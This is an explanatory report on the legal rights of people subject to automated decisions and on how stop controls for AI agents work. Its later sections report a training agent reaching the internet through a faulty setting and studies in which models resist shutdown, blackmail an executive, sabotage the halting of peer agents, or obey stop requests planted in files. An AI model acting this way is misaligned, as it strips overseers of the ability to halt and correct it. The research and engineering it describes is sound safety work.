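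The second company, a parcel carrier, also rejects her automatically but offers an appeal. She could not have opted out of the automated decision, but she can now send in the correct dates, and a person with the power to reverse the rejection must consider them. She has the same right to an explanation as at the retailer. However, the carrier may take up to 90 days to answer, and the regulations do not require it to keep the job open.

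The third is a hotel chain where software ranks the applicants and a recruiter decides. The recruiter understands the ranking, reads the clerk's file alongside it and is free to disagree. This meets all three conditions, so these rules do not entitle the clerk to a notice, an opt-out, an explanation of the ranking or an appeal. She still has her general right to see and correct her personal data, and discrimination law still protects her. If the recruiter had read only the top fifty files and hers was ranked nine-hundredth, no human would have analysed her result, and the rules would probably apply to her rejection.

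If one of the companies ignores its duties, the clerk can complain to the agency, which enforces the rules with the state's attorney general. The National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* lists the maximum fine for 2025–2026 as $2,633 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example given in a recital is online recruitment without human intervention. The Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so companies must comply even if no one invokes it.

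A company may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. In those cases the company must offer an appeal as well as have a legal ground, whereas in California a company that offers an appeal does not have to offer an opt-out.

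In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the Court reasoned, the borrower might get no explanation of the score, because the bank would generally be unable to give one and the agency would have no duty to.

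The judgment makes a token reviewer less useful to a European employer. If the hotel chain bought its ranking from an outside firm and its recruiters nearly always followed it, the ranking itself could be the prohibited decision. The chain would still fall outside Article 22 if its recruiters really weighed each file, much as in California. The retailer would have to show that one of the three grounds applies. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated sifting to produce a shortlist. The case for it is much weaker when a vacancy has sixty applicants.

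In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening this test as part of its Digital Omnibus, in a separate bill from the AI Act amendments. The proposal rewrites the right not to be subject to automated decisions as a list of conditions under which companies may make them. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The retailer with sixty applicants would then have a much better argument, and the applicant would have to rely more on contesting the result.

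### The United Kingdom and Colorado

The UK has already largely replaced the right to refuse automated decisions with a right to contest them. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that generally permit significant automated decisions, as long as the company has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. The company must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits, including explicit consent in many cases, remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement" and lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as such involvement.

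Colorado also relies on rights that apply after the decision, but its law covers more decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies whenever an automated output "materially influences" a decision about education, work, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. A ranking that a human takes into account is enough, so the law would cover the hotel chain. The company must post a notice before using the technology. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, it must describe the technology's role and explain the person's rights, which include correcting inaccurate data and obtaining "meaningful human review".

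Colorado requires more of that reviewer than California does. Besides having authority and training, the reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. However, the company must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with thousands of rejected applicants may interpret that phrase as allowing it to refuse many reviews. Colorado's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules that could narrow the phrase's meaning.

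Colorado's new AI law gives people no right to refuse an automated decision beforehand. The state's general privacy law does let consumers opt out of profiling for similar decisions, but it excludes job applicants. Governor Jared Polis signed the new AI law on 14 May 2026 to replace a broader one from 2024. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law, now calls it "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

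| Law | Can a person refuse beforehand? | Can she contest afterwards? | Does a genuine human decision-maker take the company outside the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, unless an exception applies | Only if the business relies on the appeal exception | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is prohibited by default; she can withhold consent but cannot block a decision that a contract requires or a law authorises | Yes, for decisions based on a contract or consent; otherwise as the authorising law provides | Yes, but not if the company draws strongly on an automated score |
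| United Kingdom | Generally no, except for some decisions that use sensitive data | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No | Yes, as far as commercially reasonable | No |

### Appeals or opt-outs

One argument for appeals is that people know more when they appeal than when they decide whether to opt out. The clerk has to make the opt-out decision before anything has gone wrong, based on a notice she has little reason to read closely. When she appeals, she knows the result, may know the reason, and can point to the wrong dates. An appeal also helps people who never noticed the opt-out link. Opting out may not get her better treatment, either. Businesses told the California agency that manual alternatives may not exist in practice, and that human decisions are slower and more prone to error. An applicant who suspects the recruiter of prejudice might reasonably prefer the software.

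But an appeal cannot undo the processing. California's example of hiring software includes tools that evaluate applicants' vocal intonation, facial expressions and gestures. Someone who objects to a machine analysing her face gains little from a human looking at the score afterwards. The business also chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal. The California Privacy Protection Agency describes the appeal exception as giving businesses flexibility in how they address people's concerns, but businesses have an incentive to choose the option that fewer people will use.

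California also weakened appeals by removing a requirement that businesses notify people of an unfavourable automated decision. Critics quoted in the California Privacy Protection Agency's replies objected that people would lose the reminder when they were most interested in it. The agency answered that it wanted to simplify implementation. A rejected applicant's instructions for appealing may therefore be in a notice that she clicked past weeks earlier. Colorado's 30-day explanation suits appeals better, and combining it with California's fixed deadline for an answer would improve both laws.

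A prompt appeal is probably more useful than an opt-out to someone who mainly wants the job, but only an opt-out helps someone who objects to the analysis itself. California's hiring exception is more harmful than the appeal exception because it lets an employer withhold both the opt-out and the appeal.

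## How stop controls are built into AI agents

A stop control has to reach an agent that is already running, whereas an opt-out has to keep one person's data out of a system. Engineers can halt an agent at five points, from the model itself to the chips it runs on. Halting it further from the model depends less on the model but tends to interrupt more unrelated work.

| Where the halt happens | What stops | What may keep running | How fast | Who can order it | What it may break |
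|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | Whatever the model drops in response | Everything else | When the model next reads its messages | Anyone who can write to the agent | Little, because the agent can tidy up |
| Program that runs the agent | The cycle of requests and actions | Actions already sent, jobs started elsewhere | Usually seconds | The user or operator | A half-finished task |
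| Credentials and access | Use of one account, tool or model | Anything that doesn't need that access | Seconds, or until a token expires | An administrator or the service's owner | Other programs that share the credential |
| Cloud account or server | Everything on the machine | Work on other machines | Seconds to minutes | The account holder or cloud company | Healthy agents on the same machine, unsaved work |
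| Chip | All computing on the chip | Chips outside the scheme | Up to the remaining life of a licence | Whoever issues the licences | Every customer's work on the chip |

### Why a typed "stop" is only a request

A language model receives a typed "stop" as more text, alongside its original task and the record of what it has done. It may end the task, finish the current step first or carry on. Developers train models to comply, but the message cannot force them to. In many agents, the model also reads nothing new while a command is running, so a "stop" sent during a long command waits until the command finishes. A typed message is still a sensible first step when nothing urgent is happening, because the model can finish a half-written email or list the remaining steps.

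The program around the model can halt the agent without the model's cooperation. In ServiceNow's business software, a user can cancel a running agent workflow from a menu in the side panel, without an administrator's help. The program then stops passing requests between the model and its tools, but it cannot recall a request it has already sent.

Revoking an agent's credential can block its requests at the service that receives them. For example, an email service checks an agent's token before sending a message for it. If an administrator has revoked the token and the service checks for revocation, it rejects the request regardless of the model's output.

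Revoking an agent's access can take several steps. Okta, which manages logins for companies, requires an administrator to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises its tokens. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens. A token it already holds may work until it expires, unless the receiving service checks for revocation, so short-lived tokens make this kind of halt faster.

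### Servers and chips

Shutting down the server ends the agent's program without the program's cooperation, but other agents often share the machine. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, complains that a shutdown takes every healthy agent on the machine offline and still allows several minutes of damage. MuleSoft has reason to stress the problem because it sells an alternative, but shutting down any shared machine would take its healthy agents offline.

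A stop control built into the chips would be broader still. At a conference in September 2025, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for real-time kill switches in AI computing clusters. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports his argument that much safety work is done in software and assumes that people can turn off the hardware.

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI chips that need a licence to run. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks" that check for a valid licence. The issuer would sign the licence cryptographically, and each block would generate a fresh random number that the licence must match, so an old licence could not be reused. The large number of blocks is meant to make the chip resist physical tampering, and Petrie argues that manufacturers could build them from standard circuit components.

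How quickly a licence scheme can stop a chip depends on how long each licence lasts. If licences last a day, withholding the next one may take a day to have an effect, but if they last a minute, a brief fault at the issuer could stop a whole data centre. The scheme is also far too coarse for stopping an agent that is deleting the wrong files, because it would stop everyone else's work on the same chip. It makes more sense as a last resort against models on independent servers, which California's experts thought would be hard to disable. Even then, it would work only on servers with the new chips, and whoever issued the licences would have great power over the owners of those servers.

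### OpenAI's monitoring and halt system

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of a system for halting AI agents at a leading developer. The company rebuilt its controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes monitoring as one of several overlapping protections, along with training models to behave as intended, confining them to isolated environments and blocking dangerous requests.

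NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's monitoring, which starts with automated checks. Simple detectors examine patterns of activity inside the model and flag anything that might be a problem, even though this causes some false alarms. An AI reviewer then examines the flagged activity and a random 5% of the rest, reading the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Activity from training runs of the most capable models goes straight to this reviewer. If the reviewer finds the activity suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. In August, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

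When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Separately, it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in its monitoring.

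The halt goes through Control Room, a central system that OpenAI announced on 9 November. Each research job has an identification number, which it sends to the inference engine (the software and hardware that run the model) whenever it needs model output. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and rejects the request if someone has stopped the job. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers' own programs vary too much and change too often to hold critical protections reliably.

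OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of the same name that covers all research jobs that use model output. Output stops within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. The delay arises because the system stores recent permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company's aim of reducing the delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, the engines running the models refuse every request until it recovers. OpenAI's public products run on separate infrastructure with their own means of taking a model down.

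Control Room cuts off the model's output, but the research program may continue without new output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many halts were false alarms.

The 35 seconds are only part of the delay, because they begin only when someone decides to use the switch. On 20 September, seven weeks before the announcement, an agent in training found a faulty network setting and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The job stopped about two and a half hours after that, so a faster switch would hardly have helped. The alarm was genuine, so if the 30-minute rule applied to it,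 the halt came about two hours late. OpenAI's newer arrangement addresses this delay by stopping the job automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

MuleSoft sells a control for companies that run agents but do not develop the models. It works at the model proxy, a gateway that passes an agent's requests to a model. The product's documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a detection policy that flags risky behaviour, such as leaks of personal data, and a separate kill-switch policy that blocks an agent's access to the proxy.

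In MuleSoft's system, a person has to decide to stop an agent. An administrator logs in, opens the security page, finds the flagged agent, reads its history, chooses "Quarantine agent" and confirms. The gateway then refuses the agent's requests. These steps guard against hasty shutdowns, but someone has to be on duty to take them, and MuleSoft's own example of an emergency is an agent that goes wrong on a Saturday afternoon. After an alert, the system by default suppresses repeat alerts about the same agent and problem for an hour, though the customer can shorten this to a minute.

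MuleSoft advertises broader stop controls than its documentation describes. In a blog post, it promises to stop a single request, a session, one agent or a customer's entire operation, and to block a quarantined agent at every proxy at once. The documentation explains only how to quarantine individual agents, and this works only at proxies where the customer has applied the kill-switch policy. The customer must also apply the detection policy to each proxy individually, and without detection rules that policy detects nothing and forwards every request. A company could therefore own the product and show an auditor the policy, but still have agents that it cannot stop this way.

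### Losses at five files a second

Suppose an agent removing duplicates from a company's shared drive starts deleting the originals too, at five files a second. If it stops one second after the order to halt, the company loses 5 more files. The company loses 175 if stopping takes 35 seconds, 9,000 if it takes 30 minutes, and 45,000 if it takes two and a half hours, as it did in September's incident.

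These figures leave out the time before anyone gives the order. The full loss is:

files lost = 5 × (seconds to notice + seconds to decide + seconds to halt)

If an agent deletes five files a second, and its owner takes ten minutes to notice and another minute to decide to stop it, 3,300 files are gone before the halt begins. A halt that takes one second raises the total to 3,305, and one that takes 35 seconds raises it to 3,475, so the faster switch saves 170 files, or about 5%. Noticing the problem five minutes earlier would save 1,500 files, almost nine times as many.

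Where a stop control acts can matter more than how fast it acts. An agent that deletes five files a second has probably written a short script to do it, and the script would keep running if the control cut off only the model. Revoking the agent's access to the drive would stop the deletions. A limit of 100 deletions without approval would cap the loss even if nobody was watching, and a recycle bin would make most of the deleted files recoverable. Payments and published documents are much harder to take back, so agents that handle them need tighter limits set in advance.

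### Halting in the middle of a task

To reach a safe state, an agent's program has to deal with the step in progress. One solution is an orderly stop with a time limit. Workato's *Stop an on-prem agent* describes this for a connector, an ordinary program that links a company's network to Workato's service. When told to stop, the connector shuts down in a way that protects pending requests, with a default limit of 30 seconds.

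Letting a pending request finish is dangerous when that request is the problem. In the file example, up to 150 more files could be lost during a 30-second grace period. An operator therefore needs both an orderly stop and an immediate one, and has to know which suits the emergency. MuleSoft advises customers to define both in writing, in advance, for every critical agent, and to rehearse a halt and a restore on an agent that is not in live use. Engineers also plan industrial emergency stops in advance.

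Designers can also arrange a task so that it is safe to halt at any point. For example, an agent moving customer records to a new database can copy everything and check the copy before deleting the originals, so that at least one complete set survives whenever the halt comes. If it instead deleted each record before writing it to the new database, a halt between the two steps would destroy that record. Databases can also group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Neither technique can undo an email to a customer, so the agent's program should leave such steps until last and log them so that a person can send a correction.

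A halt system must also fail safely. Control Room rejects all requests when it breaks down, much as a well-designed chemical plant goes into a safe state when it loses power. In research, this means lost time and money. A hospital that relied on an agent to pass on urgent test results would need a fallback, such as a nurse who phones the ward, before adopting the same rule.

### Who may give the order

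Requiring strong proof of identity to use a stop control helps prevent pranks and sabotage, but it may exclude the person who sees the problem. Quarantining an agent in MuleSoft's product, for example, requires an account with several administrative permissions. A sales assistant who notices on a Saturday that the agent is sending customers the wrong prices probably has none of them. ServiceNow's cancel button is easier to access, but only users of the software can press it.

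Checks can be stricter for restarting an agent than for pausing it, because a mistaken pause usually only delays work, whereas a mistaken restart can let harm continue. It makes sense to let any user pause the task they are using an agent for, let only a few people halt all the company's agents, and apply the strictest checks to restarts. An agent's credentials should not let it restore its own access. Pausing also needs stricter checks where even a short pause is dangerous or expensive, as with an agent that balances an electricity grid.

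The system must also identify the right agent. MuleSoft's kill switch compares identities character by character. Its detection policy must read an agent's identity from the same place as the kill switch, or an administrator could flag one identity and block another. The company also tells customers to register each agent under its own name and number, because blocking a faulty agent would also block a healthy one that shares its identity.

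### Manual and automatic triggers

Okta's kill switch is manual, so policy violations and strange behaviour don't activate it. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes an automatic one for a narrow fault, in which a trigger keeps starting an agent on the same records. The software counts the repetitions, sends alerts and can disable the trigger once the count passes a threshold. This is mainly to avoid wasted expense. The fault suits automation because a program can count the repetitions and disabling the trigger doesn't affect other work.

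Automatic halts are harder to justify when the signal is ambiguous. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. If every flag caused a halt, the company would interrupt 100 normal sessions a day. With one real emergency a week, it would make about 700 false halts for each necessary one, and staff would soon want to turn off the automatic halts.

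Requiring human approval for each halt avoids this, but the reviewer's delay adds to the loss. OpenAI combines automatic stops with human review, which is better than relying on either alone. A job stops at once after a clear breach, such as a model in training reaching the internet. People review less certain cases and must pause the job if they cannot clear it in time. A company without round-the-clock staff could let the monitor pause an agent automatically and have a person decide whether to end the task when staff return.

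### Restarting, and the case for a cheap pause

Resuming can take far longer than stopping. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused model output for research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each job individually before resuming it. A significant number were still paused in mid-August. After the September incident, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

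An ordinary agent rarely needs that much investigation, but its operator should at least correct the cause before restarting it, or the agent may repeat the mistake. The agent also needs to check what changed during the halt. Suppose an agent stops on Friday while reordering stock, and a manager places the order by hand on Saturday. If the agent resumes on Monday exactly where it left off, the warehouse receives everything twice. MuleSoft advertises that a single "Restore" returns an agent to its exact state before the halt. This is convenient after a false alarm but would cause the double order here.

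How hard an agent is to restart also affects whether people stop it. Herrmann argues that people avoid an emergency stop if restarting the system is hard, so they also need a pause that is easy to resume from. This argument is central to his case for "intervenability", the ability to step into an automated process briefly, change its course and hand control back. MuleSoft makes much the same argument to its customers, saying that operators hesitate when a warning is ambiguous and that acting early is rational when the action is easy to reverse.

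An operator who weighs only the costs should stop an agent when the probability of trouble, multiplied by the harm a stop would prevent, exceeds the cost of stopping. If a stop would prevent $10,000 of harm and restarting costs $2,000, she should act only when she thinks trouble is more than 20% likely. If a pause costs $50 and prevents the same harm, the threshold falls to 0.5%, so a vague suspicion is enough. Real operators do not calculate like this, and MuleSoft gives no figures on how its customers behave, but an overseer who expects to be blamed for losing an afternoon's work has a reason to wait.

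Herrmann argues that an overseer needs to be able both to intervene and to interrupt, even if a provider can read the EU's stop clause as requiring only one. A well-designed pause also suspends the agent's credentials until a person lets it continue. Otherwise, scripts and scheduled jobs can keep running while the operator believes she has stopped the harm.

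## Whether AI systems accept being stopped

Some stop controls depend on the agent's cooperation, because an agent could ignore a typed "stop" or tamper with a switch within its reach. Theorists have worked out when an agent would have a reason to avoid being stopped, and experimenters have told AI models to stop and recorded how the models responded.

### Why an agent might have a reason to keep running

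An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death. If its goal is to fetch coffee, staying on helps it reach that goal because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer, 2026, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*). The same is true of an agent that books flights or computes the digits of pi. Researchers call staying on an "instrumentally convergent" goal because it is a means to many different ends.

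The general argument doesn't yet show that agents are likely to resist being stopped. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, and that some of them, such as respecting what people want, may give it reason not to avoid shutdown. Predicting resistance requires knowing what the agent's goals are and how it weighs them, which the general argument doesn't specify.

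### The off-switch game

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game, a small mathematical model of an agent whose only aim is to serve a human but which is unsure what the human wants. The agent can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who either lets it go ahead or switches it off (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*).

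Suppose the agent proposes to delete a folder that looks like a duplicate. If it deletes the folder, there is an 80% chance that the folder is a duplicate and the human gains 10, and a 20% chance that it is the only copy and the human loses 20. Switching the agent off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human blocks the bad deletion.

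The agent therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, and the reason comes from its own aim. Now suppose the human errs with probability q, blocking a good deletion or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × (−20) × q = 8 − 12q

Deferring is worth more than 4, the value of acting without asking, only when the human's error rate q is below 1/3. If the human errs a tenth of the time, deferring is worth 6.8, so the agent should still ask. Its value falls to 2 if the human errs half the time, and the agent then serves the human better by going ahead without asking.

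The more confident an agent is that its action is right, the more reliable a human must be for deferring to be worthwhile. If the deletion is right with probability 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5q, where q is the probability that the human errs. The agent should therefore defer only to someone who errs less than about 9.5% of the time.

An agent has less reason to defer to people who use the off switch badly. If an overseer has approval fatigue and allows everything, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting, so the agent loses nothing by bypassing her. If she panics and blocks everything, deferring is worth 0. Training overseers and giving them time to review each case would help even if the agent were built perfectly.

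The game, which belongs to a family of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), assumes that the programmers have given the agent the right aim and the right amount of uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects that people want a shutdown button mainly for cases where the programmers got something wrong. It argues instead for a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works despite large errors elsewhere in the system. This proposal is close to the engineers' preference for halts that bypass the model.

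### Learners, planners and absolute priorities

A 2016 result by Orseau and Armstrong concerns interruptions in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good outcomes. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for every box it delivers, and a supervisor keeps switching it off near the loading dock. The robot earns less there, so it may learn to avoid the dock or disable the off switch. In other set-ups it may learn to seek interruptions. Perez summarizes the finding that engineers can make only some learning algorithms "safely interruptible", so that interruptions do not teach the system these habits. The result assumes that the agent learns to respond to the switch through repeated interruptions, so we can infer little from it about an agent that can read about its off switch and plan around it before anyone has used it.

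Elliott Thornley's theorems deal with agents that plan. In the first, which Thorstad sets out in detail, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. An agent that prefers to stay on, however slightly, will try to make a press less likely, and one that prefers to shut down will try to get the button pressed. For example, if an agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 2, and the chance of a press is 30% if it does nothing and 10% if it interferes, then leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6. Interfering has an expected value of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2, so the agent interferes. Thornley also proves that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome or the other.

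The disputed assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found but drops it when asked. The dog's preference can depend on the request. If the agent in the numerical example counts tampering as a loss of 2, tampering is worth 7.2 to it and it leaves the button alone. But if the task is worth 100 instead of 10, tampering gains it 19.6, and a penalty of 2 no longer stops it.

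On an ordinary scale of value, a valuable enough task can outweigh any finite penalty for disobeying a stop command. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank obedience to the command above everything else. The agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only when they tie.

The ranking assumes that obeying is always safe, but Perez notes that this is true only if the surrounding systems can handle the halt. An agent that followed the ranking literally would also give up any amount of useful work for a tiny reduction in the risk of disobeying, for instance by checking every second whether anyone has told it to stop. Benavoli and colleagues concede that the rule would be hard for a model to learn from examples of people's preferences, a common way to train language models.

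*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks an agent's priorities. It proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so an agent that obeys every stop command can still do harm before anyone gives one.

Conitzer proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its fallback. The agent would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed software environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so an agent with any dangerous ability, such as unrestricted access to the web, could escape it and reach a shutdown button. A dangerously capable agent would therefore shut itself down, while a weaker one would do its assigned work because it couldn't reach the button.

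This works only if the designers foresee every dangerous ability and connect each of them to the button. Perez stresses that the guarantee also depends on developers no longer building stronger systems once one has shut itself down. Conitzer himself worries that they would just strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. He also imagines a system that fails to reach the button for years, until people depend on it for many things, and then succeeds.

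These planning results all describe agents that pursue a definite objective. Conitzer says that the goal in a prompt is only one influence on the output of today's language models, and that training is another. Researchers can use the theory to decide where to look for problems, but they still have to test the models.

### Shutdown during an unfinished task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the most extensive early test, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. In the set-up Thorstad describes, a model worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would run a script that shut it down. It counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

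Telling the models in the user's message to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction, to comply even if the task remained unfinished, left Grok 4 at 67%. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Schlatter and colleagues also put the instruction in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and should outrank anything a user types. Benavoli and colleagues report that most models then became more likely to resist.

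Part of this resistance was probably confusion. The models had a task to finish and no reason to see the shutdown as anything but an obstacle. The resistance disappeared when Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind told three leading models how to shut themselves down, and also when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model. Thorstad concludes that the findings are weak evidence about cases in which the request and the reasons for it are clear, and adds that most of the thirteen models resisted little. This is a fair reply to predictions of catastrophe, but it is less reassuring for a stop control, because a person who sees her files disappearing will type "stop" without carefully explaining why.

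In 2025, Anthropic researchers put models in a simulated company and threatened them with replacement. Five leading models blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, finds the design flawed because harmful action was the only option that preserved the model's goal. The models may therefore have been solving the problem the test set them, and some reasoned about what was good for the company rather than about their own survival. The review judges self-preservation in current models "weakly plausible".

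### Agents that protect other agents

Many companies now use one agent to supervise others, so it matters whether an agent will let someone shut down another. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found models scheming, deceiving and sabotaging to keep other models running, which they called "peer preservation", according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

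The presence of other agents can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* compares four models that faced shutdown decisions with and without peers. With peers, the rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. The results also included a pattern of full compliance.

A larger study, by the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, appeared in September 2026. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) attributes it to the researcher Thilo Hagendorff and his team. Etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that, across 17 models, groups of agents sabotaged the shutdown of one of their members in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The agents had no task to finish and were told only to explore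 their surroundings, so the researchers could rule out the explanation that fits the maths problems, that a model was just trying to complete its work.

What changed the rate is more useful than the rate itself:

- Sabotage became more common with more agents, and when the shutdown looked final.
- It became less common when the agent due for shutdown was a stranger to the group.
- An explicit ban reduced it but did not end it.
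- Presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably.
- An unrelated task almost eliminated it, but it rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown.

An agent at work usually has an unrelated task, so 38.3% is a poor estimate for an ordinary office. But the same results suggest some simple precautions. A company can pause its agents regularly so that halts are routine, and it can assign the job of stopping them to ordinary software or a person rather than to another agent in the group.

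### More realistic tests

Resistance was much less common in tests that did not involve a crisis. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models in ordinary workplace scenarios with no harmful instructions. Each scenario included a temptation to do something risky, such as leaking data or deceiving someone, and at least one safe option. Agents took the risky action in 15.8% of cases where the temptation was to avoid shutdown, compared with 26.0% where it was to save effort and 20.9% on average across all motives. These figures are rates of risky behaviour, as judged by another language model, not rates of refusal to stop.

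Blackmail occurred in 0.3% of the ordinary scenarios built to invite it, compared with 79% or more in Anthropic's simulated company. The figures are not strictly comparable because the models differ. Agents in the ordinary scenarios always had a safe alternative, which probably explains much of the gap.

The newest test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026), inserts a stop request into recordings of agents fixing software bugs or carrying out command-line tasks, and of conversations between developers and coding agents. It then gives the history to a model and records whether the model stops, postpones, refuses, or first checks a digital signature that proves who sent the request. The test used seven models, 150 recordings, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials.

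Models failed to stop in 0.8% of the bug-fixing trials, 3.6% of the command-line trials and 1.4% of the developer conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any of the three. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download and run, did worst, failing to stop in 11.7% of command-line trials.

The wording of stop requests had unexpected effects. In the developer conversations, the plainest request, which began "Stop now, please", failed most often, at 2.7% of the time overall and 18.2% with Qwen. After a warning that it had nearly used up its budget, followed by an order to stop, Kimi K3 treated the order as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

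Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. In the developer conversations, about 61% of failures came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that it was genuine. Models often cited unfinished work, though their stated reasons may not be the actual cause. In nearly a fifth of the failures in these conversations, the model got confused, agreeing to stop but choosing the "postpone" action.

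### Agents that stop too easily

Biyani and colleagues also ran the test without signatures, so the stop request arrived as plain text from an unknown source. In a separate test, they hid a stop request in files and query results that the agents read while working. Here the agents should have kept working, because anyone able to edit a file could have put the request there. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

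| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

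When stop requests are unsigned, a model that reliably obeys its operator tends to obey strangers too. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine stop request but obeyed 26 of the 32 planted ones. Fable 5 obeyed only one planted request but ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. When Fable 5 could check a signature, it made no errors. Making requests verifiable is therefore more useful than adding more urging to the prompt, at least for models like Fable 5.

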